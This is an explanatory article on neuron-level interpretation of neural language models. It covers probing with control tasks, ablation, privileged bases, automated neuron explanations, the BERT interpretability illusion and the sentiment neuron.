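# Neuron-level interpretation of neural language models

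## What a neuron is, and how studying one differs from probing a whole representation

Neuron-level interpretation is a branch of natural language processing (NLP) research that studies the individual numbers a trained neural network computes while it processes text. Language models, translation systems and similar networks turn each word into a long list of numbers. Early work mostly examined what information the list as a whole contains. From about 2015, some researchers began to study single numbers in the list, which they called neurons. They look for neurons whose values vary with a linguistic property such as past tense or plural number, rank neurons by their relevance to that property, and switch neurons off to see how the network's output changes.

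Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for the output of a single dimension of any network component, and note that other authors call the same thing a "feature", "expert" or "unit". In this broad sense, a neuron is one dimension of a vector that a network computes internally. Its activation is its value for a given token in a given text, and a representation is the whole vector of activations that a layer assigns to that token.

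### From a token to a vector

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. These vectors, called embeddings, are the same wherever the token occurs, and the layers that follow add information from the context.

Many of the early neuron studies used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sentence one token at a time and carry two vectors along as they go, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At step t the network computes a vector of candidate values g and three vectors of gate values between 0 and 1: a forget gate f, an input gate i and an output gate o. All four depend on the current token's vector and the previous hidden state. The new states are then

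c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The seventh entry of the old cell state therefore passes only into the seventh entry of the new one, scaled by the seventh entry of the forget gate. If that gate value stays near 1, a single dimension can hold a piece of information over many tokens. Researchers have used "neuron" for the entries of both c and h. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, for example, studied a translation model and a language model with 500-dimensional LSTM states.

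A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, sends the tokens of a passage through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper on shrinking transformers, write the feed-forward block as

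σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the token's vector, W₁ typically maps it to a longer vector, σ applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. A residual connection adds each block's output to its input, creating a running sum, called the residual stream, from the embeddings to the top of the network.

People have used "neuron" for two different things in a transformer. One is a dimension of a layer's output. BERT base, a much-studied model released in 2018, has 768 of these per layer, and each of its attention heads outputs another 64. The other is an MLP neuron, which is one entry of σ(xW₁ + b₁), measured before the projection W₂. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models patterned on the small version of GPT-2. Each has a residual stream 768 numbers wide and twelve layers with feed-forward blocks 3,072 wide, which gives it 36,864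 MLP neurons.

### Why the choice of vector matters

Suppose a layer has two neurons. For any verb, the first has the value 1 if the verb is in the past tense and the second has the value 1 if it is plural; otherwise each is 0. A past singular verb then has the vector (1, 0) and a present plural verb has (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns these vectors into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's value now depends on both properties, so neither represents tense alone. But if the next step in the network is multiplication by a weight matrix, building the opposite rotation into that matrix leaves the network's output unchanged. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the general form for a network of two linear layers: W₂W₁x = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x for any rotation O. A neuron in such a network could therefore represent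 any feature without changing what the network computes.

This no longer holds when there is a nonlinearity between the two layers. The ReLU function, a common choice for σ, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5), where the original network had (0, 1). The choice of axes now matters because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

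*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, makes the coordinate directions special. The paper counts the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP as having a privileged basis, but not the residual stream or word embeddings, and usually reserves the word "neuron" for the privileged case. LSTM states also fit the definition, since the gates and the tanh act on each entry separately. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but they may still fail to, for instance because the network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions (superposition).

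Brown and colleagues tested how much the axes matter in a trained image classifier. They rotated the values that enter a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer, retrained the layers above it, and repeated this up the network. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. The classifier was a small convolutional network, not a language model, but the obstacle in both is the elementwise nonlinearity.

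By contrast, one can rotate the output of a transformer layer without changing what the network computes, as long as one adjusts the weights on either side to match. Ashkboos and colleagues prove this for networks whose normalisation step between blocks only rescales each vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The nonlinearities inside the blocks don't interfere because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each block's input matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinearity and its output matrix restores it afterwards. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) carried out such rotations on a trained language model with about 200 million parameters and the required normalisation. The test loss started at about 3.02 and changed by less than it does when the same model is trained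 from a different random seed.

This result bears directly on much of the neuron research of the BERT years, which studied layer outputs, but BERT's use of LayerNorm complicates it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and then applies a separate learned gain and bias to each entry. Ashkboos and colleagues fold these steps into the neighbouring matrices of the models they compress. *QuaRot* (2024), which relies on the same theorem, assumes a network that normalises before each block. BERT normalises after each block, so its gains also act on the sum that the residual connection carries forward. A rotated BERT would need a full matrix in place of each list of gains. BERT's output coordinates are therefore not wholly arbitrary, but the architecture favours aligning a property like tense with a single coordinate much less here than it does inside the MLP.

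Training can also make coordinates special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated why a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. The extreme values remained when they removed LayerNorm's dependence on the axes, and their experiments suggested that rounding error was not the cause. They provisionally attributed the values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of every weight separately. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent has no privileged basis in its residual stream. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies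 stopped being equivalent at the first training step with Adam but stayed equivalent with plain gradient descent. These results explain why some axes stand out, but they are not evidence that linguistic properties line up with those axes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They found sets of MLP neurons about a hundred times smaller than the sets of MLP output dimensions, and they suggest this is because neurons form a privileged basis.

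### Probes and the memorisation problem

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They run a trained network over labelled sentences, record the vector for each word, and fit the classifier to the pairs of vector and label without touching the network's own weights. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, has one weight per neuron for each label. In the version of Dalvi and colleagues the probability of label l for a word with vector z is

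P(l) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ_l′ exp(θ_l′ · z)

where θ_l is the list of weights for that label.

If such a probe tells past from present verbs with 95 per cent accuracy, the vectors may encode tense. But the probe may also have learned a word list, in which "walked" is past and "sings" is present, and for that it only needs to be able to identify the word from its vector. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task to check for this. A coin toss assigns each word type the label A or B, so "walked" and "sings" might both get A while "jumped" gets B. Each word keeps its label at every occurrence, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If the same kind of probe reaches 70 per cent on the control task, its selectivity is 25 points.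 If it reaches 93 per cent, its selectivity is only 2 points, and the original 95 per cent is weak evidence that the vectors encode tense.

The gap can be large in practice. Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based model, for 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 dimensions | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
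| One hidden layer, 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy alone would favor the second probe. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang explain that word identity may be easier to extract from the first layer.

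That explanation points to a weakness in selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since the representation may itself supply what the task requires. Its prompting method scored 74.48 per cent on a part-of-speech control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicts the paper's other tests. Low selectivity is best read as a warning about memorisation, not as proof that the property is absent. Researchers still use selectivity, and adapt the control task to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, attaches the random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, because a probe could score well from position alone.

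### Which neurons, how many, and does the model use them?

Probing a whole representation tests whether a vector encodes a property such as tense, and high accuracy from a selective probe is reasonable evidence that it does. Neuron-level analysis tries to identify which dimensions encode tense, how many there are, and whether the model uses them, and probe accuracy doesn't establish any of these. In the two-number example above, a linear probe does equally well before and after the rotation because its weights can rotate along with the vectors, but the neurons that receive the large weights change completely. Two models with the same probe accuracy can also encode tense very differently. One might have a single neuron that is high for past-tense verbs and low for the rest, while the other has two hundred neurons that are each slightly higher or lower for past-tense verbs.

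Sajjad and colleagues use "focused neuron" for a neuron that represents a property by itself, and "group neurons" for neurons that represent a property only in combination. Inspecting neurons one at a time can find focused neurons but easily miss group neurons. For example, a property such as "plural and past" might depend on two neurons that each look unremarkable alone. Dalvi and colleagues estimated how many neurons a property needs by keeping only the highest-ranked few per cent, retraining the probe on those, and measuring how much of its accuracy returned.

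A probe can show that information is encoded, meaning that it can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model's output depends on it. A translation model might encode the tense of a verb in a dozen neurons that its later layers ignore, and a probe would still find it there. To test whether the model uses a neuron, researchers ablate it. They replace its activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measure how much worse the model performs. Zero is simpler, but it is an abnormal value for a neuron whose activation is usually around 5, and some of the damage may come from that abnormality. Using the average removes the neuron's variation but keeps its usual level.

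Zeroing neurons in a probe's input tests whether a ranking has found the neurons that encode a property, but only zeroing them in the model itself gives evidence about whether the model uses them. Dalvi and colleagues ran both kinds of ablation. For the second, they zeroed neurons in translation and language models and measured the drop in translation quality or word prediction.

Ablating a neuron does not show what it encodes. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, disabled two of the 768 output dimensions of BERT base, numbers 308 and 381, by setting their LayerNorm gains and biases to zero in all twelve layers. The model's loss at predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with an average of 2.31 when random pairs of other dimensions were disabled. BERT depends on these two neurons, but Kovaleva and colleagues had chosen them for the unusual size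 of their gains and biases, not for any linguistic property, and could not explain why they arise. Training can also reduce this dependence. On a test of sentence similarity, disabling both dimensions after the model's final training for the task lowered the score by 44.1 points, but disabling them before that training lowered it by only 1.6, because the rest of the network could adapt.

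## Reading what makes a neuron fire

A model can depend heavily on a neuron without anyone knowing what that neuron encodes, as with the two BERT neurons that Kovaleva and colleagues disabled. The oldest way to find out is to run text through the network, find the passages where the neuron "fires", meaning its activation is high, and work out what they have in common. In the earliest studies, people read text coloured according to the neuron's activation. By 2023, a language model was writing the descriptions.

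### Plotting activations over text

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). The neurons they looked at were entries of the cell state c, which they called cells. They ran the model over a passage and coloured each character by the value of tanh(c) for one cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

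Some cells showed a clear pattern. One had a high value at the start of each line and decayed with every character until the next newline, so its value indicated position in the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if" statement. Another had a value that rose with the depth of indentation in the code. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters in one example, even though training passed error signals back over only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first form on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

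The paper shows selected cells and does not report how many cells have a readable pattern. Karpathy elsewhere informally estimated the share at about 5 per cent, so the quotation cell is far from typical.

The model's predictions give some indirect support to these readings. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which sees only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting the newlines in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, and it also did better on closing braces in the kernel code. Its advantage on braces was small when the opening brace was up to 20 characters back and grew for distances of up to about 60. The network as a whole therefore keeps track of lines and brackets. But Karpathy and colleagues did not ablate any cells, so it remains a guess that the network uses the line-position cell to predict newlines.

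Looking at one cell at a time can also hide how many cells carry the same information. *LSTMVis* (2016), a paper on an interactive tool for browsing LSTM states, includes a test on an artificial language of nested brackets, at most four levels deep. When the researchers selected a stretch of text at the fourth level, several hidden states matched it. Sajjad and colleagues add that visualisation is subjective and takes too much human effort to cover a whole network.

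### Collecting the strongest examples

Software can at least choose the passages for a person to read. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, studied Imaginet, a model with two recurrent networks that share their word embeddings. Both networks read image captions. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts numerical features of the captioned picture. They ran captions through both networks and stored the activations in a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then sorted each row and read the three-word and five-word strings that ended at the tokens with the highest activations.

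In the image network, the 20 strings that most activated one neuron were all about home electronics, including "camera parts and" and "cords and cables". One neuron in the language model activated strongly for a vehicle followed by a verb of travel, as in "other cars driving". Another responded to a narrower pattern, as in "a dog pokes his head" and "white cat sticking his head".

Lists like these do not show whether a neuron tracks grammar or just certain words. To separate the two, Kádár and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each token's grammatical function from the activations and the last few words. A neuron gets a large weight only if it adds information that the words don't provide. One neuron they found this way in the language model activated strongly for the objects of prepositions. The strings that activated it most all had a preposition, an article and then a noun related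 to the outdoors, and the prepositions varied ("at", "in", "around", "on").

They also plotted the activation of some neurons across whole captions. The activation of one neuron in the image network rose moderately at "broccoli", fell over "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". The strings that activated it most all contained several foods. "Food" would be a poor label because the neuron mainly responds to a food that accompanies another one.

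For a comparison that did not depend on anyone's reading, Kádár and colleagues sorted each neuron's activations into 20 bins of equal size and computed their mutual information with the context:

I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) log [ p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c)) ]

Here a is the activation bin and c is either a sequence of words or a sequence of grammatical functions. The result is zero if the bin gives no information about the context. The language model's median score, relative to the image network's, was much higher for grammatical functions than for words. This measure uses all of a neuron's activations, including the low ones, but it describes a network's neurons only on average.

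Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, automated the reading as well. They studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a text, here character by character. Some of the networks classified texts and others translated. A neuron in this study is the output of one filter, averaged over all positions in the sentence. The method has four steps:

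1. Find the ten training sentences with the highest activation.
2. Parse each sentence and take every word and phrase in the parse tree as a candidate. "John hit the balls" gives "John", "the balls", "hit the balls" and so on, and a second tool splits "balls" into "ball" and "s".
3. Repeat each candidate until it is as long as an average training sentence: "the ball the ball the ball".
4. Run these strings through the network and keep the three candidates with the highest activation.

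The repetition gives short and long candidates an equal chance. Na and colleagues had first tried masking each candidate in the original sentence and measuring how far the activation fell. That method favoured long phrases, because masking "hit the ball" also masks "hit".

One neuron came out aligned with "legal", "law" and "legislative". In the last encoder layer of a translation model, one had "what", "who" and "where" and another "sure", "know" and "aware". To check the alignments across all neurons, Na and colleagues defined the concept selectivity of a neuron (unrelated to the selectivity of a probe) as

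(μ₊ − μ₋) / (max − min)

where μ₊ is its average activation on texts with the aligned candidates, μ₋ is its average on training sentences without them, and max and min are its extremes over the training set. Selectivity was highest when the texts were the repeated strings. It was lower for a single copy of the candidate and for ordinary sentences that contained it, and lowest for random sentences.

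The method partly guarantees the top result, since it picks candidates because their repeated strings activate the neuron. The ordinary sentences are a fairer test, and the neurons still did better than chance on them. Sajjad and colleagues also object that the repeated strings are ungrammatical, so a neuron might respond to the repetition itself.

The concepts that turn up also depend on the training data. In the last layer of a news classifier, the number of neurons aligned with a concept correlated with the concept's frequency in the training texts (0.73) and with its effect on the classifier's loss (0.49). The method can only return words and phrases. For one neuron, the top sentences shared a positive or negative tone but hardly any wording, and the method returned phrases like "very disappointing". Other researchers had by then found a single LSTM neuron that tracks sentiment, but this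 method cannot produce "sentiment" as a label.

### Generating inputs instead of searching for them

Both methods can find only what the corpus contains. If a neuron responds to food words and to sports words, but the two rarely occur together, the top examples may show only one of them. Researchers who study image networks avoid this limit by using gradient ascent. They start from a random image and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. This is harder with text because words can't be changed gradually, and there is no word halfway between "horse" and "motorcycle".

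Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried several ways around this. Optimising the word embeddings directly gave vectors that corresponded to no real word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest one. What worked was to optimise a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position of a five-word string:

p = softmax[ (log q + g) / τ ]

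Here q is the distribution being optimised, g is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. At a high temperature, p blends many words, and gradient ascent can adjust this blend continuously. As the temperature falls, nearly all the probability moves to one word, and the final text consists of the most probable word at each position.

Poerner and colleagues tested this on their own version of Imaginet. In both networks and both layers they tested, the generated strings produced higher activations than the best strings from the captions (p < 0.001 in each case). The two kinds of string sometimes suggested different readings of a neuron. For a neuron called "race", the best string in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The generated string was "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with 13.32 (the misspelling comes from the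 model's vocabulary). The corpus string suggests a neuron for horse racing, and the generated string suggests racing in general.

The "race" neuron belongs to the language model's output layer, and its value is the score for "race" as the next word. Because its meaning was known beforehand, it is a good check on the method but not a discovery about a hidden neuron. A single neuron in the hidden layer is easy to push to its maximum, so many strings would do equally well. Poerner and colleagues therefore maximised the average of groups of correlated hidden neurons.

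Generated strings can also show which parts of a corpus example don't matter. For one neuron in the image network, the best caption string was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.44), and the generated one was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.46). "A" and "and" were apparently in the first string only because real captions contain such words. However, the generated strings are gibberish, and what drives a neuron to its highest value may have little to do with its behaviour on ordinary text.

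### Letting a language model write the description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe what the strings have in common for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the first step in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. A second language model, the explainer, receives passages with the neuron's activation on every token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.

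The second step tests that explanation. GPT-4 now acts as a simulator, which means that it uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

score = cov(s, a) / (σ_s σ_a)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. A perfect simulation scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real values score about 0. Because this needs no human judgement, OpenAI could publish an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, about 300,000 in all.

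OpenAI wrote in its announcement (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024) that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those of humans. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. They also rose with more capable explainer models, and when OpenAI trained the models under study with different activation functions.

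A low score is hard to interpret. The explainer may have missed the pattern, or the simulator may have misapplied a good explanation. There may also be no short explanation, for example because the neuron is polysemantic and responds to several unrelated things. The activation function's effect on scores suggests that the explainer is not the only problem, since changing the activation function changes the neurons themselves.

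### One neuron, four datasets

Every method so far except Poerner's starts from a neuron's activations on a particular body of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much the results depend on the choice of text. They ran BERT base, without further training, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they used the last layer's vector for the special token at the start.

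Neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in each dataset. In the Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they all began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. The pattern in each dataset was consistent enough that anyone with only that dataset would have had a convincing explanation of the neuron.

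To see how common this is, they gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction in BERT's space, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set:

| Sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
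|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The patterns were therefore mostly real, in that the top sentences did resemble one another, but random directions produced them just as often as neurons did. This is unsurprising because these neurons are coordinates of a layer's output, which have little special status. The result may not hold for MLP neurons, which Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test. They looked at earlier layers only informally but believe the illusion occurs there too.

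Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's space. The four datasets occupy separate regions, which a linear classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so the furthest sentences in any direction come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. Similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the top ten for almost any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. To check this, they scored how closely the distances among the top sentences matched the distances to their nearest neighbours. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. A few odd sentences ranked at the top for many neurons, but leaving out the most distant 10 per cent of sentences did not remove the illusion. Some of the illusion also came from the annotators, who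 differed widely in how readily they saw patterns.

Even so, there is evidence that BERT's neurons carry some stable information. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In single datasets, they found such a trend for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with the 1.7 per cent expected by chance. For 1.9 per cent of pairs, the trend appeared in all four datasets, where chance would produce almost none. The words that showed it most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which nobody would have picked out from the top ten sentences about songs or air battles.

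A list of top examples is good evidence about a neuron's strongest activations in one corpus. It doesn't cover moderate activations, which make up most of what the rest of the network receives, or show how many similar passages leave the neuron inactive. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend trying several datasets, which takes little extra effort. An explanation that holds across those datasets still needs to be tested on texts chosen to disprove it.

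### Testing explanations on chosen strings

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on the explanations from Bills and colleagues in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read each explanation strictly, as the claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the explanation and on no others. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8.

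For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. These sentences test whether the neuron fires where it should. To test whether it also fires where it shouldn't, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the data by hand and found more than 95 per cent of the sentences valid.

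The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the strings that fit their explanation (the precision). Of the strings on which they fired, 50 per cent fit (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56 out of 1. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, so an explanation that is right about strong activations can lose recall on faint ones. However, this does not account for the neuron's failure to fire on "Thursday".

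High scores from GPT-4 are compatible with these failures because of how Bills and colleagues computed them. Each score rests on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" occurs in one of the random passages. If a fraction n of all passages contain it, the probability of that is

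1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

When "2001" appears in one passage out of a thousand, the error goes unnoticed 99.5 per cent of the time. Among the 300 neurons, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, so it did not help to pick out the better explanations. However, all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether several neurons with similar explanations would do better together. They trained a linear probe on the activations of such groups, and on equally large groups of random neurons from a single layer, to predict whether a string fits the explanation:

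| Neurons in the group | F1, similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Groups of neurons did better than single neurons, but with sixteen neurons, whether their explanations matched made little difference. Huang and colleagues take the shrinking gap between matching and random neurons to mean that the search had already found most of the relevant neurons. The random column also shows that a probe can recover much of the same information from neurons whose explanations don't mention it.

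These tests concern what a neuron encodes. To see whether the model uses that information, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on the concept in the explanation and that the model solves perfectly. For a neuron explained as "years", the prompt might be "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on such a prompt but replaced the neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt with a different year, say 1998. If the neuron carries the year from the prompt to the prediction, the model should then answer 1999. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons played this role for the concepts in their explanations.

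This is a demanding standard. If twenty neurons represent the year, replacing one neuron's value leaves nineteen with the old value, and the answer may well stay at 2024 even though the model uses all twenty. The failure therefore doesn't show that the neuron is irrelevant, but it does mean that a high-scoring explanation is a poor guide to which single neuron to edit to change what a model does with a concept.

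## The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that neuron's value was enough to make the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that changing one neuron alters what GPT-2 XL, a newer and larger model, does with a concept.

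Radford and colleagues came across the neuron while testing whether a model trained only to predict text, without labels, learns good features for classifying sentences. Earlier attempts had done worse than models trained on labelled examples. The researchers suspected that this was partly because of the training text, since one well-known model had learned from books and then had to classify reviews of consumer goods. They therefore chose training text close to their main test, sentiment classification.

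### Training the model and finding the neuron

The training data consisted of more than 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes. The model reads one byte at a time, which in English text is nearly always one character, and predicts the next. It is a single-layer multiplicative LSTM, which combines the previous hidden state with the current byte by multiplication and computes the gates from the result. The cell state still updates entry by entry, as in an ordinary LSTM. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, the download page for the trained network, lists 86,245,112 parameters. One pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors.

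Radford and colleagues turned each review into features by running the model over it and applying tanh to the final cell state, which gave 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, in effect a linear probe, on these numbers. The classifier reached 91.8 per cent accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2 per cent, from an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the ensemble.

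A classifier with 4,096 weights can hardly learn from 11 examples unless most of the weights don't matter. Radford and colleagues inspected the weights and found that the classifier relied on few neurons, one of which stood out. They plotted a histogram of this neuron's final value on full-length film reviews from IMDB, which showed two peaks, with the positive and negative reviews clearly separated. A single threshold on the neuron classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues concluded that this neuron holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment.

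They also followed the neuron's value through individual reviews. It shifts sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", but OpenAI notes that it also changes a lot at the ends of sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. A simple tally of positive and negative words would not have fallen that second time.

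Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the model stores sentiment so neatly in one neuron. They suggest that sentiment helps to predict the next characters of a review, and that the LSTM's gates may favour features that line up with single neurons because the gates act on each neuron separately. The first suggestion fits the model's weaker results on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. With the full training set it reached 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier that uses only the words and short phrases in each review. Radford and colleagues note that hospitality and atmosphere matter in Yelp reviews but hardly appear in product reviews.

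### How the L1 penalty favours a single neuron

The classifier had an L1 penalty, which means that training minimises

−Σ log P(c | z) + λ Σ |θ_j|

where z is the vector of activations, c the correct label, θ_j the weight of neuron j and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose two neurons both track sentiment perfectly. One has the value 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the other has 0.5 and −0.5. The classifier needs a score of 2 for positive reviews. It can give the first neuron a weight of 2, at a cost of 2λ, or the second a weight of 4, at a cost of 4λ. Any mixture costs something in between, so the cheapest solution ignores the second neuron completely.

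An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, would give weight to both neurons. The penalty is smallest, at 3.2λ, when the first neuron has a weight of 1.6 and the second 0.8, compared with 4λ for the first neuron alone. An L1 penalty tends to select only one of several correlated neurons, so a weight of zero can mean that a neuron is irrelevant or that it repeats what a better neuron already provides. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties to avoid selecting only one neuron from such a group.

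The number of neurons the classifier keeps also depends on λ. *BARTSmiles* (2022) applies the same method to a transformer trained on descriptions of molecules, and varies the penalty's strength to control this number. For one label in a dataset on drug toxicity, the classifier scored 0.77 with one neuron and 0.987 with seven, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A strong enough penalty would leave one neuron here too, but that neuron would be a poor summary of what the model encodes.

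The L1 penalty can't explain the sentiment neuron's accuracy of 92.30 per cent, which comes from a threshold on that neuron alone and involves no penalty. If the model had spread sentiment thinly over thousands of neurons, no single neuron would have been nearly as accurate. The penalty made the neuron easy to notice, but it may also have hidden sentiment information in the rest of the network.

This use of the L1 penalty comes from the 2017 paper on Amazon reviews, but later papers often credit it to "Radford et al. (2019)". Sajjad and colleagues do so, as do Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, whose reference list identifies the 2019 work as the paper that introduced GPT-2. Radford and colleagues chose the penalty because it gave better accuracy than L2 when labels were scarce, and they then found the neuron through the resulting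 sparse weights. They did not propose a general method for ranking neurons, though both later papers describe the penalty as a way to select a few specialised ones.

### Fixing the neuron while the model writes

A language model can generate text by repeatedly choosing a byte from its predicted probabilities and using that byte as its next input. Radford and colleagues generated reviews this way while holding the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 at every step. One sample generated at 1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one generated at −1 included a complaint that a package was blank and had no barcode.

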